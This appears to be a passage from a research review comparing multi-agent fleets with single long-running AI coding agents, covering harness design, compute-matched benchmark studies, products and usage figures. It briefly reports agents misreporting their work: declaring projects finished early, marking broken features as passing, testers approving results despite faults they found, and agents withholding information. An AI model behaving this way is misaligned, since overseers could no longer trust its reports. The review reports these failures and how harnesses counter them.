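Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes an attempt to make handoffs reliable when using Claude Opus 4.5 to build a clone of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. With compaction alone, the agent tried to build everything at once and often ran out of context halfway through a feature. The agent in the next session had to guess what had happened, and spent much of its time getting the basic app to work again. Later in the project, an agent would see how much already existed and declare the job done.

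In the new harness, the first session builds no features. It writes a start-up script and a progress file, sets up a code repository, and expands the request into a list of more than 200 features. Each entry gives steps for testing the feature and a field for whether it passes, initially set to "false". For the "New Chat" button, the steps include clicking it and checking that the new conversation appears in the sidebar.

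In every later session, the agent first reads the progress file, the commit history and the feature list. It starts the app and checks that the basics still work, so that it doesn't build on a fault left by the previous session. Then it picks one unfinished feature, builds it, tests it in a browser as a user would, and marks it as passing. Finally, it commits the code and updates the progress file.

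| Failure | What the harness does about it |
|---|---|
| A session declares the project finished too early | The feature list shows everything that doesn't work yet |
| A session attempts too much and leaves features half-built | Each session works on one feature |
| The next session doesn't know what happened, or inherits hidden bugs | It reads the progress file and commits, then tests the basics |
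| A session marks a feature as done when it doesn't work | It must first test the feature in a browser |
| A session wastes time working out how to run the app | It uses the start-up script |

Agents may change only the pass field in the feature list. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured format, because models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary text. The browser tests helped a lot but didn't catch everything. For example, Claude couldn't see the browser's own pop-up alerts, so features that used them tended to have more bugs. Anthropic gives no success rates and leaves open whether specialised agents for testing or cleaning up code would do better than one general coding agent.

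### What Anthropic changed later

A written plan passes on its author's errors along with everything else. Prabaker and Wilson (2026) say in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* that the long feature list could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions.

So in the next version, which InfoQ (2026) covered in April, a planner describes the product but leaves most technical decisions open. Before each stage, the builder and a separate tester exchange files until they agree on what counts as finished. For one stage of the game maker, they agreed on 27 criteria. The tester then uses the running app and reports specific faults to the builder. Anthropic had to adjust this setup several times because early testers found real problems and then talked themselves into approving the result anyway.

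With this harness, the game maker produced a game that the engineer could play. This run also cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent's attempt, so better handoffs can't fully explain the result.

Like Devin's reviewer, the tester doesn't see the builder's reasoning. When Prabaker and Wilson tried sharing that reasoning, they found that it could also pass on the builder's misplaced confidence.

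With Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped its rule that the builder had to work on one feature at a time. The builder worked coherently on a music program for more than two hours, and the tester checked the program only at the end of each round. The stronger model needed fewer handoffs, but it still handed over unfinished work as finished. The tester found a recording button that didn't record and audio clips that users couldn't drag along the timeline.

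### Which losses will shrink?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into three groups: poor specification and system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. The second group includes agents that withheld information, ignored what others told them, or failed to ask when something was unclear. The systems studied ran on much older models, so the failure rates are now mostly of historical interest, but the categories have held up better.

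Better models have reduced some of these failures. Newer ones merge their work, and one of them usually gets the decisive fact into the group's decision. But Liu found that a stronger model mostly moves the loss to harder puzzles. The two strongest models lost little on the puzzles where weaker models lost most, and lost more on puzzles the weaker ones could hardly learn. This loss may never disappear if fleets are always used for work at the limit of their models' abilities.

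Better record-keeping helps with forgotten instructions, missing reasons and stale facts, often without changing the model. It helps less when agents work at the same time, because no record can include a decision that another agent is still making. Yan's objection is therefore much stronger against parallel writing than against a chain of sessions.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to stop agents at the same points in a real project and continue it in five ways: with the original agent and its whole history, the same agent after compaction, a new agent with the full log, a new agent with only notes, and several new agents in parallel. They would grade the finished work and check which rules, decisions and reasons had survived after one, five and ten handoffs.

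If new agents with good notes kept up with the original as handoffs accumulated, there would be little reason to keep one agent alive. If they fell steadily behind but new agents with the full log did not, that would suggest the loss came from incomplete notes rather than from replacing the agent. If only the parallel agents fell behind, that would suggest the cause was the conflicting decisions Yan describes. The original agent is a fair baseline only while its history fits in its context window. Carlini's compiler sessions produced about 70,000 tokens each, so a million-token window could hold at most 14 of them, and fewer once it includes what the agents read.

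## Fleets and single agents compared at equal compute

A fleet loses information in handoffs, but it also writes much more than a single agent does, and more writing can improve results even when the agents never communicate. So a fleet may do well because its agents work together or only because it uses more compute. Anthropic's later harness built a better game maker than a single agent did, but at more than 20 times the price. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to give each arrangement the same compute.

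### When extra attempts look like teamwork

Five agents that debate for two rounds make ten calls to a model, while an agent that answers once makes one, so comparing their accuracy doesn't hold compute equal. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates the problem with results from a study by Choi and colleagues. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, single answers were right 67.0% of the time, debating groups 71.5%, and a majority vote over five separate answers 74.7%. Debaters write five separate answers in their first round, so taking a vote at that point would have been about three points more accurate than continuing the debate, and would have cost less.

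Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies for this mistake. Among the comparisons that also included a set of independent answers, teams beat a single answer in 123, but in 53 of those they had no advantage over the independent answers. Most of those 53 advantages over a single answer were small enough to be noise. Six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, so the count doesn't show how common the mistake is in the literature.

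The audit also uses a rule for interpreting imperfect comparisons. A comparison can show that a team is better only if its rival had at least as much compute. A rival with the same compute or less is enough to show that the team is no better.

Equal compute can mean a surprisingly large number of attempts, because debaters also have to read each other's messages. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and each reads the others' latest messages, one debate costs as much as

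*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate answers, where *r* is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes and doesn't just read. For five agents and three rounds, this is 15 + 40*r*. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran such debates with a small Llama model on difficult multiple-choice questions, each cost about as much as 22 separate answers. The debaters scored 56.7%. A vote over only 16 answers scored 58.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. However, the debaters ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five agents that never spoke, so discussion can spread a mistake as well as correct it.

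### The rivals a fleet has to beat

A fair test needs two baselines. One is a single agent that may use as many tokens as the whole team. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect this agent to do well. Let *Y* be the right answer, *X* everything a worker has read, and *M* the report it writes from *X*. The data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, says that

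I(*Y*; *M*) ≤ I(*Y*; *X*)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that reads *X* itself therefore has at least as much to go on as a coordinator that reads the report.

The argument assumes that the agent makes perfect use of everything in its context, so Tran and Kiela predict that teams become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly or when the team uses more compute. Models do get worse at using their context as it fills, so the argument, though strong for short questions, is weak for projects that last a week.

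The experiments used questions that require chaining several facts together, and gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens. Single agents matched or beat the teams. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated that the teams averaged 0.7 points lower across 96 configurations. But in half of these, the "team" was one agent revising its own work. Without them, the teams average 0.2 points higher, which is practically a tie.

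The other baseline is a set of agents that work independently, followed by a selector that chooses or combines their results. It measures how much a team gains from making many attempts, without any communication during the work. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) show in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* that this baseline can be strong. They ran the same agent eight times on search and research tasks that can take hundreds of steps. A ninth agent then compared the final answers and, where the answers disagreed, searched the records of the eight runs for evidence. It read only the passages it needed, so it added 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs.

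On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, a single run of GLM-4.7-Flash answered 27% of questions correctly. At least one of eight runs was right on 59% of questions, and the ninth agent was right on 56%, about 95% as often as a selector that always picked a correct run when there was one. All eight runs failed on 41% of questions, much as the same model failed some of METR's tasks on every try.

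An experiment comparing a fleet with a single agent can't hold every resource equal at once. Eight agents working in parallel will usually finish sooner than one agent if both sides get the same total number of tokens, and will usually write more if both get the same amount of time. Researchers therefore have to decide before the test which resource to hold equal, and record the rest.

### Where coordination helped and where it hurt

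The broadest controlled comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Its latest version covers 260 configurations, which combine nine models, six benchmarks and five arrangements:

- one agent
- independent agents, whose outputs a program joins together without comparing them
- agents under a coordinator
- agents that debate as equals
- a hybrid with a coordinator and some direct messages between workers

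These are the average success rates for one agent and for a team with a coordinator, with the benchmarks in order of how well one agent did:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | One agent | With a coordinator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Searching web documents | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
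| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |

Finance Agent tasks divide well among workers: one can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third estimates the effect on operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. PlanCraft tasks can hardly be divided. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite to the grid and crafts the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory. Independent agents did worst on PlanCraft, scoring 17.0%, or 70.0% below the single agent. Averaged over all the benchmarks and kinds of team, the change from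 using a team instead of a single agent was −0.3%.

The compute was less equal than Kim and colleagues suggest when they describe the reasoning budgets as equal. They capped the total number of steps, so each team member got fewer, but teams with a coordinator still averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Those teams also had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, this makes the teams' losses more convincing and their gains less so. The single agent might have narrowed the gap on Finance Agent if it had also run for 27 turns.

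### What the 45% threshold can predict

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to stop helping once one agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. The figure comes from a regression, in which the benefit of more agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*b*

where *b* is how far the single agent's score lies above the average, in standard deviations. The benefit reaches zero at *b* = 0.17, which they convert to about 45%.

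The exact crossing point is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone could put the crossing point anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The 0.236 is also less certain when the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six benchmarks, so Kim and colleagues treat it as suggesting the direction of an effect, not confirming one.

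Arithmetic explains some of the pattern. A single agent scores 56.8% on PlanCraft, so the relative gain there could be at most 76%, and a gain of 80.8% was impossible. Chance also contributes, because a lucky score for the single agent raises the baseline and makes the team look worse by comparison.

Still, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%) on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, though each score came from only 20 tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes the threshold as a practical selection rule and not a universal principle. The table supports this reading, since no team with a coordinator gained anything when the single agent scored above 45%, but below that, one gained a lot, one stayed level and one lost. A low score for one agent is therefore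 a poor reason on its own to add more.

The full regression has an R² of 0.373, where

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

On configurations not used to fit it, the predictive model produces about 37% less squared error than always guessing the average score would. A simpler version that uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reduces the error by 36%, so the measurements of messages, redundancy and overhead add almost nothing to the predictive model's accuracy.

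The same regression picks the best of the five arrangements for 87% of configurations, compared with 20% for random choice. These results are compatible because choosing only requires ranking the arrangements correctly. If the regression predicts 50% for one agent and 60% for a team, and the true scores are 25% and 35%, both predictions are 25 points too high, but it still picks the team. The 87% applies to new configurations on benchmarks already in the regression's data. It predicts scores poorly when a whole benchmark is missing from that data, so it offers little guidance for a new kind of project.

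Kim and colleagues also report that errors grow 17.2 times among independent agents but only 4.4 times under a coordinator. Both figures are estimates, based on the text of the agents' work, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Measured by failed tasks, the factor is only 1.1 to 1.3. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time, a single agent 53.4% and agents under a coordinator 53.7%. A central check does seem to help a team, but the 17.2 applies to a group with no check at all, because nobody compared the independent agents' outputs before joining them. A good selector would probably do much better.

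### One agent with a team's tokens

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) includes both baselines. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams, where a coordinator can bring in two, four or eight specialists. They compared these teams with a single agent, a single agent that couldn't submit until it had written as many tokens as the team of eight, and eight independent agents with a selector to choose among their outputs.

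On IMO-ProofBench-Advanced, which asks for proofs of problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the results were:

| Arrangement | Score | Gain over one agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 23.8% | |
| Eight independent agents and a selector | 34.8% | 11.0 points |
| One agent with as many tokens as the team of eight | 38.8% | 15.0 points |
| Team of up to eight hires | 39.0% | 15.2 points |
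| Team of up to four hires | 45.2% | 21.4 points |

The team of eight scored well above one ordinary agent, but only 0.2 points above one agent that kept working. The independent agents, which exchanged no messages, achieved 72% of the team's gain over the ordinary agent.

The result for the team of four is harder to dismiss. That team beat a single agent by 6.4 points, although it probably used fewer tokens than the team of eight, and so fewer than the single agent had available. But picking the best of several team sizes after seeing the scores gives teams an advantage, and four wasn't the best size everywhere. Zarov and colleagues therefore use the team of eight in their main comparisons.

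The team of eight beat one agent on 11 of the 14 benchmarks that included every baseline. On those 11, extra tokens alone gave the single agent about four fifths of the team's gain, and the independent agents got about two thirds. These fractions come only from benchmarks where the team won, so they overstate its advantage. Over all 14, the team gained an average of 4.1 points, the single agent with extra tokens 3.7, and the independent agents 3.3.

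The average differences are small, but those on particular benchmarks are larger. On JobBench, a set of professional tasks, the team scored 37.0%, the longer-working agent 33.0% and the independent agents 25.2%. The team also beat the independent agents by 7 points on research reports. Work like this requires combining different parts, so eight complete attempts help less. On BrowseComp-Internal, which has short answers that a selector can recognise, the independent agents scored 35.8% and the team 28.0%.

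The single-agent scores may be a little low, because about 90% of the tokens in the model's reinforcement learning came from team runs. Zarov and colleagues didn't have enough compute to train a comparable model only for working alone.

### The same score, sooner

The team's clearest advantage is speed. On average, the longer-working agent took three times as long as the team of eight, and the independent agents took about 1.8 times as long. One proof problem took the longer-working agent 132 minutes and the team 48.

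Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from logs so that a busy server couldn't distort them. They gave each agent its own clock, which advanced by a fixed amount for every token the agent read or wrote and by the measured time of each tool call. A specialist's clock started when the coordinator hired it. The time for a task was the latest time on any clock.

One agent has to write all its tokens one after another. In the team, only 26–50% of the tokens were on the longest chain of steps that had to be done in order. If writing tokens took all the time, the team would be two to four times as fast as one agent writing the same number, which is about what Zarov and colleagues found. Independent agents also run in parallel, but each does the whole task, and the selector has to wait for the slowest and then read all eight attempts.

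Hiring also takes time. On HealthBench, where an attempt takes less than three minutes, the team took three times as long as one agent working normally. In an experiment with fixed research times, the team wrote worse reports than one agent at three minutes but better ones at five, ten and 20. Whether users should pay for the extra speed depends on how much their time is worth.

### Coding and 12-hour tasks

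The results are less favourable to fleets on software, the kind of project they are best known for. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, one agent scored 48.3% and the team of eight 41.6%. On a hard version of SWE-Bench Pro, one agent scored 27.5%, a team of two 35.3% and the team of eight 23.5%. On ProgramBench, where the agents rebuild programs, one agent scored 30.6% and the team of eight 31.2%.

These differences are all too small to prove much. The SWE-Bench Pro percentages are consistent with 51 attempts, in which case the drop from one agent to eight hires would be only two attempts. The results do rule out a large benefit from using a team, since the team wrote several times as much as one agent and still did no better. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) likewise reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. These results concern bounded tasks with interdependent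 code, whereas workers on the Bun port could translate hundreds of files separately.

EdgeBench comes closer to a long project because it gives agents up to 12 hours to work on each open-ended research or engineering problem. Zarov and colleagues ran 49 tasks four times for each team size, and scored each run on its best result so far. The single agent led at first, while the teams hired and planned. After about 24 minutes, the teams of two and four overtook it. After 12 hours, the single agent had 18.5 points, the team of two 19.2, the team of four 19.8, and the team of eight 18.1.

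These gaps are small, and the comparison holds time equal rather than tokens. The team of eight almost certainly generated far more tokens than the single agent and still scored slightly lower, which is good evidence that its extra members added little. The team of four's 1.3-point lead is weaker evidence that teams help, because the comparison doesn't include a single agent that used as many tokens.

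A team of eight agents did worse than a single agent in one simulation of managing money over a long period, and better in another. On KellyBench, the single agent lost 4% of its bankroll and the team of eight lost 23%. On YC-Bench, the single agent finished with $1.25 million and the team of eight with $1.44 million, but the teams of two and four finished with less than the single agent.

### A shared store for 128 agents

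Large teams may do badly because their members have to read too much. If every agent reads every other agent's messages, total reading grows with the square of the number of agents, while sending everything through a coordinator fills up the coordinator's context. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ScaleMAS, a system that limits how much each agent reads regardless of team size.

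Its agents have no coordinator, no roles and no way to message each other. An agent publishes a finished piece of work in a shared store, with references to any earlier messages it used. Other agents search the store, and each search returns only a fixed number of results. ScaleMAS ranks a message *m* by

*s* + Rel(*m*) / (highest Rel of any message)

where Rel measures how well the words match the search. The weight *s* starts at zero, rises whenever another agent cites the message, and slowly falls if nobody does. It works much like a search engine that uses links to rank web pages.

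With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, increasing the number of agents from one to 16 raised scores from 38.1% to 65.3% on BrowseComp-Plus, and from 24.0% to 56.0% on a set of theorems to prove. The theorem scores then levelled off just below 60%, even with 128 agents. On Contradiction Audit, where agents look for contradictions that the researchers planted in software manuals, the score kept rising to 50.9% with 128 agents. Agents that debated or shared one growing context never got above 7%.

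Qi and colleagues designed Contradiction Audit to reward combining scattered information. It also doesn't penalise false reports, so larger groups can score higher just by reporting more pairs of passages. The bug-fixing results may be more informative. Four ScaleMAS agents solved 80.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks using 15.3 million tokens per task, while eight independent agents needed 28.3 million to reach the same score.

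A further test with four agents separates communication from the other benefits of the store:

| Four agents with | BrowseComp-Plus | Theorems | SWE-bench Verified | Contradiction Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared store | 55.1% | 42.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% |
| A private store each | 46.8% | 38.0% | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| No store | 38.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% | 8.1% |

On BrowseComp-Plus, about half of the 17-point gain came from giving each agent somewhere to keep and search its own notes, and the other half came from reading other agents' messages. On bug fixing, communication accounted for 70% of the gain. With eight agents, 24% of the correct BrowseComp-Plus answers relied on a document that another agent had found and the answering agent had never opened.

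This is better evidence for communication than Avalon-M1 provides, but an agent in ScaleMAS stops as soon as it gives an answer. Qi and colleagues didn't include a baseline in which one agent continues until it has used as many tokens as the group. That baseline erased most of the Avalon-M1 team's lead.

### 266 bugs against 21

Anthropic compared communicating and independent agents in a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The communicating group had 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine, and a forum where they could share ideas and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which reports were new and valid. Each independent agent searched an assigned part of the code. Both groups ran Claude Mythos Preview.

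The communicating group found 266 flaws, about 13 times as many as the 21 found by the independent agents. But it used 27 million tokens and they used 6.5 million, so it found about three times as many flaws per token. The group could also search anywhere, while Anthropic had told the independent agents to stay in each project's core code. About half of the group's flaws were outside the core. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw when only flaws in the core are counted.

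The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so the group missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found, even with four times as many tokens. Anthropic treats the methods as complementary because the group searched where its members expected to find flaws most easily, while the independent agents searched the places they were required to cover.

The group's members also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this sort of coordination to outperform independent agents in future. The experiment can't yet confirm this, because Anthropic didn't test whether independent agents that could search the whole codebase would also have found the easy flaws outside the core. The choice of model also made a large difference. The same kind of group running Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

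### Many agents or short-lived agents?

These experiments compare many agents with one. They provide much less evidence about short-lived agents, because most members of these teams last for the whole task. Avalon-M1's specialists keep their own contexts until the work ends or the coordinator dismisses them. ScaleMAS agents work until they have an answer, and Anthropic's bug hunters stayed on the forum. Such a team can do worse than a single agent because its members disagree or duplicate work, even if replacing agents does no harm.

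The single agents also did not keep their full history. Avalon-M1 has a context window of about 131,000 tokens, but at the writing speed that Zarov and colleagues assumed, one agent could produce almost 400,000 tokens in 132 minutes. The agent that nearly matched the team of eight on proofs had therefore probably compacted its history several times.

Qi and colleagues come closest to testing lifespan. They compare ScaleMAS with other systems, including one with a coordinator whose workers each report once and end. ScaleMAS did better at similar compute, but the two systems differ in many other ways, including whether there is a coordinator. In another test, ScaleMAS agents missed four out of five steps at random. A group of eight still solved 22.0% of the theorems, compared with 2.0% for one agent that missed as many steps. This shows that the store can keep a group going despite interruptions.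 But the agents still had their old contexts when they returned, so the test doesn't show how well a new agent would do.

The largest runs don't compare fleets with single long-running agents at equal compute either. Zarov and colleagues note that nobody tried a single agent on the Navier–Stokes problem. They also cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks, where scores rose as teams grew to up to 100 agents, but each addition helped less. Those tests varied the number of agents but not how long each one lasted.

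To test the effect of agent lifespan, researchers would need to give the same project to one long-running agent, a chain of fresh sessions, a team whose members stay, and a fleet that replaces each worker after every task. All four would use the same model, tools and tests, and could save notes in the same place. The fleet's coordinator should last for the whole project in half of the runs and restart regularly in the other half. Otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether a good result came from the short-lived workers or the long-lived coordinator.

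The systems being compared should have the same total budget for tokens read and written. Zarov and colleagues matched only the tokens that agents write, which would be misleading here because both kinds of agent also use compute to read. Short-lived agents reread the notes and code each time they start, while a long-running agent processes its long history at every step. Testing at several budgets would show whether the ranking changes as projects grow, and including a set of independent agents with a selector would show how much of the result comes from repeated attempts.

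The projects should be long enough to fill a context window many times, and some should change halfway through. If Yan is right, the long-running agent should do better when a new requirement affects an old decision whose reasons nobody wrote down. If Cotra's extreme version is right, the chain of fresh sessions should do about as well as the long-running agent. If Lin is right, the fleet should do well as long as its coordinator keeps the goal, even if none of its workers do.

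Cost probably explains why nobody has published such an experiment. Researchers would need around 390 projects per arrangement to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in success rate between two arrangements that succeed about half the time. If each project cost $20,000, as Carlini's compiler did, that would be nearly $8 million per arrangement. Researchers would need considerably fewer projects if they scored each one by the share of hidden tests it passes and gave every arrangement the same set of projects.

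## What users choose, and what they pay in money, time and attention

Users' choices between fleets and single long-running agents for real work can show whether demand is moving toward fleets, and what people hope to get from them. These choices can't replace an experiment at equal compute, because they depend on what companies sell, how they charge for it and how far users trust the models.

### What is on sale

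In 2025, people who ran agents in parallel usually sent separate jobs to background coding agents, which work on a remote machine while the user does something else. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) describes using OpenAI's Codex Cloud this way, often from his phone, and trying similar products from GitHub and Google. He coordinated the agents himself, deciding what each should do and reading what came back.

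In January 2026, Moonshot, a Chinese AI lab, gave the job of directing subagents to the model itself. Willison (2026) quotes the company's claim that Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents and finish up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. If both figures came from the same run, about 21% of the work would have been sequential, according to Amdahl's law. Willison asked the model to split the work of building a software plugin into ten tasks for parallel agents. It produced realistic tasks and identified the dependencies between them, though this tested only its planning.

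OpenAI made subagents generally available in Codex in March. That summer, the Codex app gained a feature that lets one thread, or agent session, start other threads and send them messages. Groth (2026), a solo Mac app developer, recalls in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* that the feature got little notice. He used it to set up an orchestrator for each of his projects.

Anthropic launched Claude Code Projects in September. Its manual, *Claude がプロジェクトで進行中の作業を調整する* ("Claude coordinates ongoing work in a project"), describes one long-running conversation in which a coordinator starts a thread for each task. The coordinator sees what the threads report, but not every step they take. In October, Anthropic added dynamic workflows to Claude Managed Agents, its service for companies that build their own agents. Digital Matters' *Dynamic Workflows in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) notes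 that once an agent's script is running, the agent can't send the workers follow-up messages.

| Product | How long a worker lasts | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Codex threads, as Groth used them | One piece of work | The orchestrator's thread and a list of priorities on GitHub |
| Claude Code Projects | One piece of work, sometimes followed by more in the same area | The coordinator's conversation, the project's instructions and memory, and the code |
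| Dynamic workflows | Until the run ends, when the server archives it | The results, which go to the agent that started the run |
| Cursor Projects | One delegated task | The coordinator's context and a set of files shared by all the agents |

Most of these products combine short-lived workers with a long-running coordinator, so customers who buy a fleet usually buy a long-running agent too. Fleet sales are therefore poor evidence that customers don't want long-running agents.

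### Did buyers or sellers start it?

Users were running several agents at once before most of these products existed. By October 2025, Willison had been hearing about it from other engineers "for a while", and was sceptical until he started doing it himself. He quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, who was then running three to eight Codex agents in a grid of terminal windows. Churchill ran his own fleet for months before Anthropic launched Projects, and says the coordination took a weekend to build. When Anthropic redesigned its desktop app for parallel sessions in April 2026, it presented the change as catching up with its users. Thurrott's *Anthropic Redesigns Claude App on Desktop for Parallel Agents* quotes the company's description of how coding now feels, with "many things in flight, and you in the orchestrator seat".

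Whether a seller benefits from encouraging fleets depends partly on how it charges. A company that charges by the token earns more when a customer's agents use more tokens, but a customer on a flat monthly subscription costs the company more by using a fleet. Anthropic directs some work away from its fleet products. It recommends an ordinary session for a single task, such as fixing an unreliable login test, and a project only when the goal will outlast one session and keep producing new tasks.

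According to Digital Matters, the newest configuration of Managed Agents turns on both subagents and workflows by default, so an agent that a company moves to it can start a fleet without anyone asking for one. Anthropic suggests telling the agent to present its plan and wait, but the service doesn't enforce this. If Anthropic published the number of workflow runs, the figure would include runs the agent chose to start as well as those customers asked for.

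### What the usage figures measure

Anthropic has released the most detailed public figures on turns, the stretches in which an agent works without waiting for the user. The Decoder reports that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

The rise was steady. Anthropic points out that better models alone would probably have produced a jump at each release. Users who gradually trust an agent with more would produce a steadier rise. Anthropic's study, reprinted in The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found a similar change among its own staff. Between August and December, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic calls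 the result a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

Latent Space reports that the longest turns got shorter for a while in early 2026, when the number of users suddenly doubled. New users who watched their agents more closely could have caused this, even if existing users didn't change their habits.

Anthropic compares the length of these turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours. In a passage quoted on the website Ftrain, Anthropic warns that the two aren't directly comparable, since a time horizon isn't a running time. The turn figures also predate Projects, and probably understate how long agents run now.

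Turn length can't distinguish fleets from single long-running agents. A coordinator's turn might last an hour while dozens of workers start and finish, and a script that opens a new session for each task could run all night but record only short turns. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analyses Claude Code independently of Anthropic, but it also focuses on the longest turns.

In its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people, Anthropic says users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. A count of sessions running at once would be more useful, but the sample has fewer than two sessions per person on average, so it can't show how many each person had open. OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub don't seem to have published that number either.

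The best evidence of parallel use comes from inside Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. One agent running day and night would work 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so the average employee must have had more than one agent running for at least part of the time. Anthropic is an extreme case, since its employees build the product and one of them described an "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything.

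### Several jobs, or one job divided

Six agents per employee could mean a fleet working on one goal or six agents working on unrelated tasks. Only the fleet involves choosing between dividing a project and giving it to one agent. Most published accounts by individual users describe agents working on unrelated tasks.

Early on, Willison used parallel agents for small, separate tasks. One agent might test whether two libraries work together while another removed a warning from a test suite, and he concentrated on one significant change himself. His most extreme case then was running agents in six terminal windows with the same prompt, each upgrading a different plugin. The upgrades shared one goal in a sense, but no agent needed to know what the others were doing.

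Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a fleet of agents that works on eight of his code repositories. Five times a day, a computer starts a new coordinating agent, which queues tasks in order of priority: broken main versions, failing proposals, his review comments, then open issues. A new worker takes each task. All the agents end with the run, and only what is saved on disk or on GitHub remains, including 98 notes on past problems, some of which correct earlier notes. The fleet did useful work for five months without a long-running agent, but most of it was maintenance, where the next task seldom depends on the reasons behind the last one.

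Groth's system comes closer to dividing one goal among agents, because his agents develop whole products. But he gives each agent an outcome, defined as "a result worth independently prioritizing and accepting", which favors work that is easy to separate.

Most of the evidence on dividing a single goal among agents comes from companies that sell the tools. Anthropic's examples for Projects include moving an app off an outdated database library and updating every service a company runs to meet new code-checking rules. Cursor has used its own version for migrations of a few hundred pull requests. Robbins and Lindh report that new users of Cursor's Projects merge 30% more pull requests, and that people who work mainly in Projects merge six times as many. The second figure probably reflects who adopts the product as much as what it does, since someone with hundreds of similar changes to make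 has the most reason to use it. Both figures would also rise if agents split the same work into smaller pull requests.

### When is finishing sooner worth the tokens?

Anthropic's estimate that fleets use three to ten times as many tokens makes it possible to work out roughly when they pay. Say that one agent would take *T* hours and cost *C* dollars, and that a fleet would use *m* times the tokens, finish *s* times as fast and need extra checking that costs *E*. The fleet is worth it if finishing an hour sooner is worth more than

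((*m* − 1)*C* + *E*) / (*T* − *T*/*s*)

Suppose a job would take one agent eight hours and cost $40, and a fleet would finish it in a third of the time, saving five hours and 20 minutes. That speedup is a generous assumption, because Anthropic says fleets often take longer overall. If the fleet's work also needs an extra half hour of checking by someone who costs $100 an hour, each hour saved must be worth at least $24 to justify a fleet that uses three times as many tokens as the single agent, and $77 for one that uses ten times as many.

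A company whose website is down would readily pay either price. But if a user starts a job at 6 pm and nobody looks at the result until 9 am, it makes no difference that the fleet finishes at 8:40 pm and the single agent at 2 am. Much of the work people send to background agents is like this, so a preference for running agents overnight isn't evidence of a preference for fleets.

Falling prices favour fleets, but they don't reduce the time users spend checking the work. Anthropic says in *Building always-on agents* (2026) that Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks, compared with 40% less on typical work. If the cost of running the agents in the example fell by 78%, the thresholds would drop to about $13 and $24. At three times the tokens, the half hour of checking would then make up about three quarters of the fleet's extra cost, up from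 38%.

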